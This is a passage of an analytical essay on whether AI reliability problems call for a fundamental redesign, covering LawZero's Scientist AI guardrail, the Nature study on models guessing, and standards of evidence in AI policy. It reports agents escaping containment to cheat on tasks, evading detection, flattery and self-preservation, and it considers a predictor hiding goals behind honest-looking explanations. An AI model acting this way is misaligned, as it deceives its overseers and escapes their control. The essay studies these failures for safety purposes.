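The third stage measures the increase in log-odds, so a small absolute increase in risk counts for more when the harm is rare. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 50% to 50.1% adds only 0.004. With a threshold of 0.5, the code would block the first answer and release the second, though both add a tenth of a percentage point.

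The training also follows a rule that the researchers call consequence invariance, which forbids rewarding the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. They illustrate the rule with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast affects the direction. A forecaster that preferred 7 could use its forecasts to push the number towards 7 from either side. A forecaster that satisfies the rule can't do this, because any pull towards 7 must come with an equal pull towards −7. The researchers point out that the protection has gaps. For example, the rule would not stop a forecaster from steering the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

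#### The failures it is meant to address

In September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, listed the failures that worry him. That year AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. He also lists flattery and signs of self-preservation. He hypothesizes that these failures come from training, in which models first imitate people, who have goals, and then learn by trial and error to get rewards.

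The failures in the *Nature* study are different. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument, and a wrong sum is usually that kind of mistake. A more relevant, separate argument about accuracy is that, with enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be highly confident where the evidence doesn't justify it. That would deal with reckless guessing, but only as computation grows without limit. With limited computation, the design relies on safety margins and on withholding doubtful answers.

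#### What the safety argument proves

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit despite the checks in the third stage:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers sort randomly initialised Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

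The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the conclusion depends on the values of R and C. The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't measure R or C.

The researchers themselves raise the objection that a powerful enough predictor might develop goals anyway. It might learn to steer the world towards events that are easier to predict, and hide this behind honest-looking explanations. They reply that the training data are fixed in advance, so the predictor would gain nothing by steering the world, and that a sustained deception would show up as errors that training penalises. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words, and that consequence invariance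 is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Their reply therefore supports trying the design, but only weakly supports relying on it untested.

#### What exists so far

Very little of this had been publicly tested by late 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify the first stage only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. The research listed on LawZero's website includes an experiment on whether existing language models notice interference with their internal workings, but no results from a trained Predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

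LawZero's claim that this design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety is about the theory. In practice, the rule against rewarding consequences excludes much of the trial-and-error training that developers use to make agents useful, and nobody has shown how capable a system can become without that training. Capability matters even for a system that only monitors others. Bengio, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, says a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

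*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and that LawZero hasn't decided what its final product will be. Used as a guardrail, even the most radical design on the list supervises other agents from the outside and leaves them unchanged.

### The evidence compared

The table separates the evidence for each problem from the evidence for its remedy.

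| Proposal | Fundamental? | Evidence of the problem | Evidence for the remedy | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | No | Strong: people accept wrong answers | Weak: people miss errors even when looking for them | False alarms that people learn to ignore |
| Reject option | Yes, if trained in | Strong: guessing persisted for years | Good in small models, suggestive in released ones | Needless refusals, lower accuracy |
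| External supervisor | Depends on what counts as the system | Strong, as above | Limited, and depends on the supervisor's accuracy | Blocked right answers, especially with good models |
| New training terms | Yes | Strong for models up to 2023 | Untested in the *Nature* study | Worse results on hard questions |
| Specialised systems | Yes, in scope | Strong in general, but varies by field | Weak: a vendor's own test | Lost breadth |
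| Hybrid systems | Yes, if part of the design | Good for exact tasks, anecdotal for common sense | Strong where an exact procedure exists | Failures to use the tool |
| World models | Yes | Mostly examples and theory | Good for video and robots, little for language | Unknown for language tasks |
| Scientist AI | Yes alone, no as a guardrail | Documented for agents, but a different problem | A theory with unmeasured quantities | Withheld answers, perhaps lost capability |

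Apart from hybrids, the larger changes have less evidence behind them, partly because they are expensive to try. This doesn't mean they would work less well. But someone who wants to act now on the failures in the *Nature* study has much better grounds for rewarding models for saying "I don't know" than for abandoning language models.

### Whether reasoning models were the shift

Even if every proposal had been tested, people could still disagree about whether the fundamental shift recommended in the *Nature* study was needed. Developers have since made tools and written-out reasoning standard, and models now get many more questions right. Some can say that developers fixed the faults within the old approach, so no shift was needed, while others can say that reasoning and tools were the shift.

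The experts disagree on how to classify reasoning training. Pablo Haya Coll called OpenAI's first reasoning model a new paradigm. Bengio includes reasoning training among the kinds of reinforcement learning in the current method, and he wants developers to revisit that method. Under the definition above, reasoning training changes what developers train a model to do, but so did human feedback, which the *Nature* study counts as shaping up.

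Tool use causes the same confusion. In 2022 Marcus exempted language models "hybridized with symbolic systems" from his criticism. When chatbots began to run their own code, he could count their success as support for his view, and in 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI. A defender of language models could answer that the network writing the code was still a language model trained in much the usual way.

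If "fundamental shift" means whatever change turns out to fix the problem, the claim that a shift is necessary can't be false, and it can't support any particular course of action. A result that both sides would have claimed as a success has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Naming the change in advance avoids this. Marcus partly did so in his bet about GPT-4, which applied only if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 with more data. A success by a different kind of system would not have counted against him. But OpenAI disclosed so little about GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't fully check whether it met this condition.

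Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that no single architectural advance can produce artificial general intelligence, and that scaling up can't do so by itself. He makes five predictions based on this claim, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would prove it wrong. Without these predictions, "no single advance" could be stretched as easily as "fundamental shift", because any success could be interpreted as involving two advances.

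The *Nature* recommendation could take a similar form. Suppose the claim is that models will keep guessing at questions they can't answer unless developers penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know". Researchers would first publish the test questions and the error rate they will accept. They would then train two models of the same size on the same text, using the penalty for only one. If the model without the penalty meets the standard, the shift was unnecessary. If neither model does, it was the wrong shift. The claim survives only if the model with the penalty passes and the other fails.

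## The value judgement, and how much evidence is enough

Researchers can find out what a penalty for wrong answers does by training one model with it and another without it. They still have to choose how many wrong answers are acceptable, because the experiment doesn't measure that. This choice is part of the Value premise, the claim that the flaw matters enough to warrant the change.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is the usual source for the idea that no "ought" follows from "is" statements alone. He also made a related claim about motives, according to *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that reason can discover that A causes B, but that this knowledge never concerns people who are indifferent to both. For example, a developer may learn that rewarding only right answers makes a model guess, but if she doesn't mind guessing,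 this gives her no motive to change the reward.

The logical claim is harder to state precisely than it looks. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, credits the philosopher Arthur Prior with showing in 1960 that its simplest formulation fails. Prior's method works with any fact, such as a model getting a sum wrong. It follows from that fact that "either the model got the sum wrong or developers ought to redesign it", because an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is. If that sentence counts as an "ought", then an "ought" follows from an "is". If it doesn't, then combining it with "the model did not get the sum wrong" gives "developers ought to redesign it", so an "ought" follows from two statements that aren't "oughts".

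Neither version helps anyone argue for a redesign. The either-or sentence is true only because the model got the sum wrong, so it gives developers no instruction. To derive one, they would have to believe that the model got the sum right, and then they would have no reason to accept the either-or sentence. Philosophers have proposed several repaired formulations, including Singer's own, but in practice an argument for a redesign still needs a premise about what matters.

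### The missing premise in the *Nature* argument

Zhou and colleagues come close to stating that premise. In their abstract, they call for a fundamental shift, particularly in high-stakes areas, where "a predictable distribution of errors is paramount". Calling predictability "paramount" is a value judgement, because it ranks predictability above other things people want from a model. In their discussion, they call reliance on human oversight "a hazard", especially where the truth is critical.

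Almost everyone would agree that unpredictable errors are bad, other things being equal. But a model with more predictable errors may also answer fewer questions, so the argument needs a stronger premise, for example that developers should make a system's errors predictable even if it becomes less capable. This premise is plausible for calculating drug doses and much less plausible for suggesting names for a pet.

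The conclusion is also wider than the stated reason. A premise about hospitals supports changing the systems that hospitals use, but Zhou and colleagues recommend a shift in general-purpose AI, most urgently in high-stakes areas. They could support this wider recommendation by adding that people will ask ordinary chatbots medical questions whatever the developers advise, so developers have to build every general-purpose system with such questions in mind. That view is reasonable, but it rests partly on a factual claim about users that the study didn't test.

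### When "less reliable" means "worse"

Which model is better depends on how it will be used. Suppose an old model answers 50% of questions correctly, avoids 45% and gets 5% wrong, while a new one answers 75% correctly, avoids 5% and gets 20% wrong. The new model scores worse on the *Nature* study's measure of prudence, the share of replies that aren't wrong (80% against 95%).

To find out which model is better to have, give a right answer 1 point, an avoided question 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The average scores are

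old model: 0.50 − 0.05λ

new model: 0.75 − 0.20λ

The new model is better if 0.25 is greater than 0.15λ, so if λ is below 5/3. In other words, a person should prefer it unless one wrong answer does more harm than one and two-thirds right answers do good. (In terms of the confidence target, a λ of 5/3 means answering only when at least 62.5% sure.)

| λ | Old model | New model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
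| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | New |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | New |
| 5/3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Equal |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Old |
| 10 | 0 | −1.25 | Old, or no model |

Someone looking for ideas for a crossword clue may have a λ close to zero, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a moment. For a nurse who looks up a dose and acts on the answer, λ could be far above 10, in which case both models do more harm than good. The two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which model is better.

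The simple score also leaves out two things that affect the result, which are the harm avoidance can do, for instance when somebody has no one else to ask, and users' ability to catch wrong answers. If each avoided question loses a quarter of a point, the new model is better up to a λ of 7/3. If avoidance carries no penalty, but users catch 60% of the wrong answers and are unharmed by those, the limit rises from 5/3 to about 4.2. The *Nature* team's second survey, in which participants often accepted wrong answers, is therefore relevant to the value judgement as well as to measurement, because it helps us estimate how much harm a wrong answer is likely to do.

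The same general-purpose model serves the crossword solver and the nurse. Zhou and colleagues want developers to find "the right level of avoidance", but a single level can't be right for both. A developer could let users or companies set the level for each purpose, or choose one level for everybody and accept that it will suit some people badly.

The new model should be compared with a possible redesign as well as with the old model. Suppose a redesigned model answers 70% correctly, avoids 22% and gets 8% wrong. It beats the new model whenever λ is above about 0.4 and beats the old one whenever λ is below about 6.7. For most uses between those values, the new model is better than the old one, but that is irrelevant because the redesigned model is better than either. The decision then depends on what the redesign would cost and how likely it is to perform as hoped.

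### Whether findings contain value judgements too

So far the value judgement has entered only after the measurements. Some philosophers think it enters earlier, when scientists decide that a finding is well enough supported to announce. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives the classic argument ("qua" means "as"). It has four premises:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
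2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, scientists must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

Therefore, Rudner concludes, scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

He compares two claims from factory testing, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would demand much more confidence in the claim about the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever considered the question in that form.

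Rudner deliberately avoids some easier arguments for the same conclusion, such as that scientists choose their topics according to their values. A critic can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science, but it is harder to argue that deciding whether to accept a hypothesis is outside science. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in that decision "inductive risk".

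#### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He agrees that nobody can sensibly accept a hypothesis without weighing how bad a mistake would be, and concludes that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should say how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it, and the evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If a scientist accepts the hypothesis for all uses, a doctor could rely on it without enough evidence, while rejecting it would keep a vet from using a vaccine that is safe enough for monkeys. Applying the strictest standard to every use doesn't solve the problem,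 because it is too strict for the less dangerous ones. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the hypothesis is true, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use the vaccine.

General laws make the problem worse because people will use them in many different decisions that nobody can list in advance. The statement "larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" resembles such a law. It could influence a hospital's purchasing, a start-up's choice of architecture or a student's decision to double-check an essay, and a mistake would have different consequences in each case.

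Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He argues that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.8. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he lists the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He admits other difficulties, including that his account doesn't much resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability for them.

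Publishing a probability is an action, and a scientist who publishes 0.8 has decided that further checking isn't worth the trouble. Rudner's point holds at least for that decision, although Jeffrey can fairly say that believing something to degree 0.8 isn't the same as accepting a statement about one's belief.

#### Choices made before there is a probability

Douglas gives a different reply to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists take inductive risks throughout a study, long before they have a probability to report. Her example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Experts have since re-examined the same rat liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency and for the paper industry, and each examination produced a different tumour count.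 In the industry's review, seven pathologists disagreed on how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will miss some cancers, so dioxin will look safer than it is, leading to underregulation that harms public health. Calling every borderline slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and the resulting overregulation costs industry money. Because regulators see only the totals, they can't make this trade-off themselves. Douglas therefore thinks that scientists have to consider the consequences of error whenever they can foresee them. She doesn't think scientists may favour a result because they want it to be true, and she sees little to gain from considering the consequences of error where error is extremely unlikely.

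Language models produce borderline replies as well. Suppose a model answers "I'm not sure, but I think it's 4905" to a sum whose answer is 4005. A marker could call this incorrect, because it contains a wrong number, or avoidant, because it warns the user. With thousands of such replies, the choice could decide whether a model looks prudent. Anyone who later sees only the model's 80% score cannot reclassify the replies.

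Open data reduce this problem because a critic with different priorities can mark the *Nature* study's borderline cases again. But few people who use a study will do that, and someone still has to choose which result goes in the abstract.

#### Saying less

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by hedging. Betz agrees with Douglas that anyone who has to choose between "dioxin has a safe dose" and "dioxin has no safe dose" on poor evidence must decide which mistake to risk. But in his view, scientists who advise on policy don't have to choose, because they can analyse the data in each plausible way and report the whole range of results. They can say that an outcome is possible, or that nobody has been able to rule it out. They can also make a claim conditional, as in "if these error rates are acceptable, then ...".

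Betz cares about this for democratic reasons. If scientists build their own moral views into their results, a few experts help set goals that elected institutions ought to set. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. It distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a quantity that scientists hardly understand to one for which they can state a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. When scientists know little about a quantity, the authors can simply say so.

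Douglas also answered this, in a later book that Betz quotes. She argues that a statement about uncertainty may itself be wrong, and scientists must decide whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. People take such facts for granted in every decision, and the remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

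Other philosophers are unconvinced. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel's method doesn't remove the need to "translate" claims. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that there are practical reasons why advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. For instance, an adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" has to round her opinion up or down, and she may reasonably ask which would do less harm if she is wrong.

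Betz is right that a sufficiently weak claim is safe, but weakening a claim also makes it less informative. "It is possible that human feedback makes models guess" was true before anyone ran an experiment. A developer deciding whether to spend a large part of her budget needs to know if the chance is nearer 10% or 50%, and "possible" covers both. Somebody has to decide how much risk of error to accept for more precision, and that depends on what the developer will do with the answer. Betz's suggestion of reporting results under several assumptions works better, because it gives her more information and leaves the choice to her.

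### What this means for researchers who recommend

These philosophers disagree about whether a finding contains a value judgement, but on all their views a recommendation does. Jeffrey and Betz want to keep science free of such judgements by separating findings from decisions. A call for a fundamental shift belongs with the decisions, so their defences of value-free science do not cover it.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues hedge the finding but not the recommendation. Following Betz's advice, they might write, "If predictable errors matter more than the number of right answers, as they may in medicine, these results are a reason to train models differently." The condition takes about a dozen words, and it lets readers with different priorities see that the recommendation may not apply to them.

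Some critics worry that decision-makers will ignore advice with so many conditions. Betz says that the critics he cites have no detailed evidence for this. The press release for the *Nature* study gives the worry some support, because it dropped qualifications that the article had included. Still, stating the conditions is better than leaving them out, even if journalists may cut them.

Rudner's argument also implies that the same evidence can be strong enough for one response and too weak for another. A mistaken finding that leads only to more research wastes a few months' work, but one that leads a company to abandon an architecture could waste years. The evidence in such papers can therefore be enough to justify announcing a finding but not enough to justify recommending the largest response to it.

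### A threshold for acting

For such choices, Jeffrey uses a standard rule: take the action with the highest expected value. He imagines someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If she would enjoy skating as much as she would hate getting wet, she should skate, and she can do so without being certain, or pretending to be certain, that the ice will hold.

For a redesign, let P be the probability that it works, G the gain if it does and C the cost, which developers pay either way. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of the redesign is P × G − C, so developers should go ahead if

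P × G > C, or equivalently P > C/G

G and C express the Value premise, because they record how much people care about the flaw and about what they give up to remove it. P covers the other four premises. Suppose measurement has a probability of 0.8, persistence 0.8 if measurement holds, cause 0.8 if both of those hold, and remedy 0.8 if all three do. Then

P = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Because each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true, the multiplication doesn't require the four doubts to be independent.

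In this example, a redesign costs 50 and would gain 100, while a smaller change costs 2 and would gain 20. The numbers are invented, and P is the same for both changes to keep the comparison simple.

| | Cost | Gain if it works | P needed | Expected value at P = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | −9 |
| Smaller change | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | +6 |

The redesign fails and the smaller change passes on the same evidence. The redesign would pass only if each of the four steps had a probability of about 0.84, whereas 0.57 per step would be enough for the smaller change. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on which change is being proposed.

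People who agree about the evidence can also reach different decisions. Somebody who values removing the flaw at 200 instead of 100 needs a P of only 0.25, so she should support the redesign. Her disagreement with a more sceptical colleague is about values, so another benchmark won't resolve it.

The rule can work with rough ranges, which helps answer the objection that nobody knows these probabilities. Jeffrey reports that many statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning any. If each step has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, P lies between 0.24 and 0.66. The smaller change passes throughout that range, so there is no need to settle the exact figure. The redesign fails at one end and passes at the other, so better evidence could change the decision.

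### What further evidence is worth

Suppose developers could find out for certain, at no cost and without delay, whether the redesign would work. There is a 41% chance that it would, in which case they would spend 50 to gain 100. Otherwise they would do nothing. Their average net gain would be 0.41 × 50, or about 20. Without the information, their best choice is to do nothing, which is worth zero, so they should be willing to pay up to about 20 to find out.

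The same information about the smaller change is worth only about 1. Developers should make that change even without the information, so having it could save them only the cost of 2 in the 59% of cases where the change fails. It would be a mistake to demand years of research before a smaller change just because a larger one needs it.

The value of a study also depends on what it tests. A perfect study of the Measurement premise would be worth only about 1 to someone considering the redesign, because even confirming that the test measures reliability would raise P only to 0.51, barely above the threshold. A small trial of the redesign itself could be worth much more. If such a trial succeeds 90% of the time when the full redesign would work and 20% of the time when it wouldn't, a success would raise P from 0.41 to 0.76, a failure would lower it to 0.08, and the trial would be worth about 12.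 A rough test of a remedy may therefore inform the decision more than another careful demonstration that models make mistakes.

Waiting reduces these values. If the gain of 100 would arrive evenly over a fixed five-year period, a year's delay leaves 80 to gain and lowers the value of certainty from 20 to about 12. After two years that value is about 4, and after three it is zero, because the remaining gain is less than the cost. This is a serious problem for AI research, where several new models may appear during one study. But delay can help if the next generation of models does not have the flaw.

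Evidence is also expensive. Douglas cites an estimate of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. Adding more rats is one of the few ways to reduce both false alarms and missed effects. With a fixed amount of data, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Similarly, the experiment most relevant to an AI redesign, training two large models that differ in one respect, may cost nearly as much as the redesign.

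### Other routes to the same conclusion

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make a conclusion look less probable than it is. The result, 0.41, is the probability that this argument succeeds, and the redesign might be worthwhile even if the argument fails. A new training target could reduce wrong answers even if the old target didn't cause them, and a new architecture might be cheaper to run.

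Suppose the redesign still has a 20% chance of bringing the same gain if the argument fails, which has a probability of 0.59. This adds about 0.12 to P, raising it to 0.53, so the redesign now passes. Even a 16% chance would be enough, so an advocate doesn't need a very strong second argument to change the result.

People can also set the probability of each step too low by forgetting that it assumes the earlier steps are true. Someone may doubt that a new reward would stop guessing mainly because she doesn't know whether the old reward causes it. Once she assumes that it does, her confidence in the new reward should rise, perhaps to 0.95. Dividing an argument into enough steps and cautiously giving each one 0.8 will also make almost any conclusion look improbable.

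These are good reasons to estimate the overall probability directly as a check, but they don't show that the steps are useless. An advocate who relies on another route has to say what it is, and that route will have its own premises. The claim that a redesign "might help anyway" applies equally to every proposed redesign, including incompatible ones. Another route may also deliver only part of the gain. For example, a cheaper architecture would be welcome, but it wouldn't make errors more predictable for a hospital.

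### Changes that developers can undo

The threshold of 0.50 assumes that developers must pay the whole 50 at once. If they can spend 10 on a first stage that reveals whether the redesign works, and the other 40 only if it does, the expected value is

0.41 × (100 − 40) − 10 ≈ 15

The same redesign now passes comfortably, because P only has to exceed 0.17. If undoing a failed redesign would instead add 30 to the loss, P would have to exceed 0.62. A change therefore needs less evidence if it can be stopped or reversed.

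Some changes to language models are easier to reverse than others. If a company trains a model to say "I don't know" more often, it can keep the previous version and restore it if users complain. Giving up language models altogether would be harder to reverse, because the company would lose staff and experience that it couldn't easily recover. As a middle option, a company could develop a new architecture alongside its existing products and move users over only when the new system does better.

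Keeping the present design can have irreversible effects too. If a patient dies because a model recommended a fatal dose, retraining the model can't undo the death. If doctors stop checking answers because the model is usually right, they lose skill at catching its mistakes, and improving the model later won't restore that skill. A fair comparison means judging whether a needless change or a failure to change would be harder to put right.

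### Precaution in both directions

Some harms seem to call for a more cautious rule than expected value, such as the precautionary principle. Under one well-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The threshold already allows for this version, since a cheap measure against a large harm passes at a low probability.

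Under stronger versions, people should guard against the worst case even if they can't say how likely it is. The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which Jeffrey discusses, has this effect because it requires choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Jeffrey calls it "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy, because following it means treating nature as an opponent who wants to hurt whoever is deciding. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says nobody has explained when.

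In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that extreme caution is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what caution would make them give up, and face an outcome they can't accept. Wrong answers to ordinary questions fit these conditions poorly, because researchers can measure how often such errors occur and users care a great deal about the right answers they would lose. The dangers that worry Yoshua Bengio, such as AI agents that escape their developers' control, fit the conditions better.

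The minimax rule doesn't always favour a redesign, even where it applies. Suppose a serious flaw causes a loss of 100 units and the redesign causes a loss of 50.

| | Flaw is serious, redesign removes it | No serious flaw | Flaw is serious, redesign doesn't remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the design | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Redesign | −50 | −50 | −150 |

If the redesign is certain to remove any flaw, only the first two outcomes are possible. The worst result of keeping the design is then −100 and the worst result of redesigning is −50, so the rule favours the redesign. If the redesign might fail, its worst result is −150, and the rule favours keeping the design. Anyone who cites precaution to support a redesign therefore has to show that the redesign would work, and this is the premise with the least evidence for most of the larger proposals.

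The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that there are risks on every side, so a strict precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting. A new architecture would have faults that nobody has yet catalogued, whereas researchers have spent years documenting those of language models. A model that declines more often could leave someone without help when no doctor is available. In Douglas's dioxin example, too, there is harm from regulating too much and from regulating too little.

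The case for precaution is clearer when deciding where to use a model than when deciding how to build one. With a λ of 10, the new model in the earlier example loses 1.25 points per question, so a hospital does better by not using it. Not using the model costs much less than a redesign, and the hospital can reverse that decision as soon as a better model passes its tests.

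## Standards of evidence proposed and used for AI decisions

A developer who knows her own costs can work out how likely a redesign must be to succeed before she should attempt it. When a government is considering a rule for everybody, people first have to agree who must supply the evidence and how good it has to be. On 24 September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

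The immediate subject was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. The AI policy publication Transformer reported that calls for "evidence-based policy" had suddenly increased around that time, and that many of the people making them doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

Bommasani and colleagues don't define "highly committal" or say how high the standard is. A law forcing every developer to adopt a new architecture would surely count, but the *Nature* results probably wouldn't be enough to justify it. They show that models up to 2023 made errors people didn't expect, but the study didn't measure whether those errors hurt anyone.

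The group also wants researchers to measure "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what existing technologies already pose. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions about drug doses. If people would otherwise have used a search engine and got a dangerous answer 3% of the time, the chatbot's marginal risk is minus one percentage point. If they would have asked a pharmacist who gives a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, it is plus 1.9 points. The *Nature* study compares models with one another, so it can't be used to calculate marginal risk.

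Their most practical idea is a blueprint that sets out in advance how to respond to possible findings. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help criminals attack power stations might still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can. By July 2025 the group had grown to twenty and was recommending such "if-then" rules by name, citing their use in fiscal and climate policy. It also put more weight on producing evidence, arguing that governments should require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and should protect outside researchers who test the models.

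### The case against a high bar

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence doesn't accumulate evenly, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some problems. Some effects are harder to measure than others. For example, checking that a model no longer makes openly prejudiced statements is fairly easy, but finding the subtler associations that remain is much harder. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong.

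A third gap concerns disasters that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 28% if the flights are treated as independent trials.

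These arguments apply more to the effects of the flaw in the *Nature* study than to the flaw itself. Wrong answers are among the easiest things to count, so a high standard of evidence wouldn't cause anyone to overlook them. It is much harder to find out what happens to people who act on those answers, because someone who takes a wrong dose may never report that a chatbot suggested it.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They print three statements that are hard to tell apart with the subject blacked out, and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a critic of climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

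This history is a good reason to be suspicious of demands for more evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular demand is wrong. The evidence against smoking was already strong in 1965, since the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that it caused lung cancer. The danger was also real in all four historical cases. To find out how often "wait for more evidence" is bad advice, one would have to include false alarms too.

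#### Who was asking for more evidence

Casper and colleagues also say that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. The article listed only their academic affiliations. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had other affiliations, without saying which.

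The group disclosed more in July 2025. Its declaration listed company ties for three of the five, Fei-Fei Li, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. It also listed ties that Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, including a part-time job at Meta, consulting work for Nvidia and a seat on the board of Inflection AI. It listed no company for the other two, Joelle Pineau and Gaël Varoquaux, whose positions may have changed by then.

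The charge about disclosure was fair, because a legislator who reads a call for caution should know who might profit from it. But the charge doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The same people also asked for disclosure rules that would burden their own companies, which one wouldn't expect if they only wanted delay.

By 2025 the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The group now cited Casper and colleagues and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of industries misusing uncertainty. The remaining disagreement is mostly about rules that prohibit developers from doing certain things.

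### Rules about what and rules about how

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules that make developers document and report what they know.

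They list 15 such measures, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one. None of the seven had a formal way for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

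Taken literally, a required redesign is a process rule, since it governs how developers build a system and leaves them free to sell it for any purpose. But Casper and colleagues favour process rules because they usually cost little and produce information, whereas a new architecture would cost a great deal and produce information only as a by-product. By that reasoning, a required redesign belongs with the substantive rules, so a lack of strong evidence is a reason not to require it, even for those who want governments to act sooner.

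The classification changes if the rule asks for evidence about a redesign. For example, a regulator could require every large developer to publish how often its models give wrong answers and how often they say "I don't know", with and without a penalty for guessing. Developers would remain free to choose a design, and the results would supply the comparison needed to decide on a redesign. This would be more expensive than filling in a form, because someone would have to train a second version of each model, so the downside would not be "practically negligible", as Casper and colleagues say it is for registration.

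### The evidence dilemma

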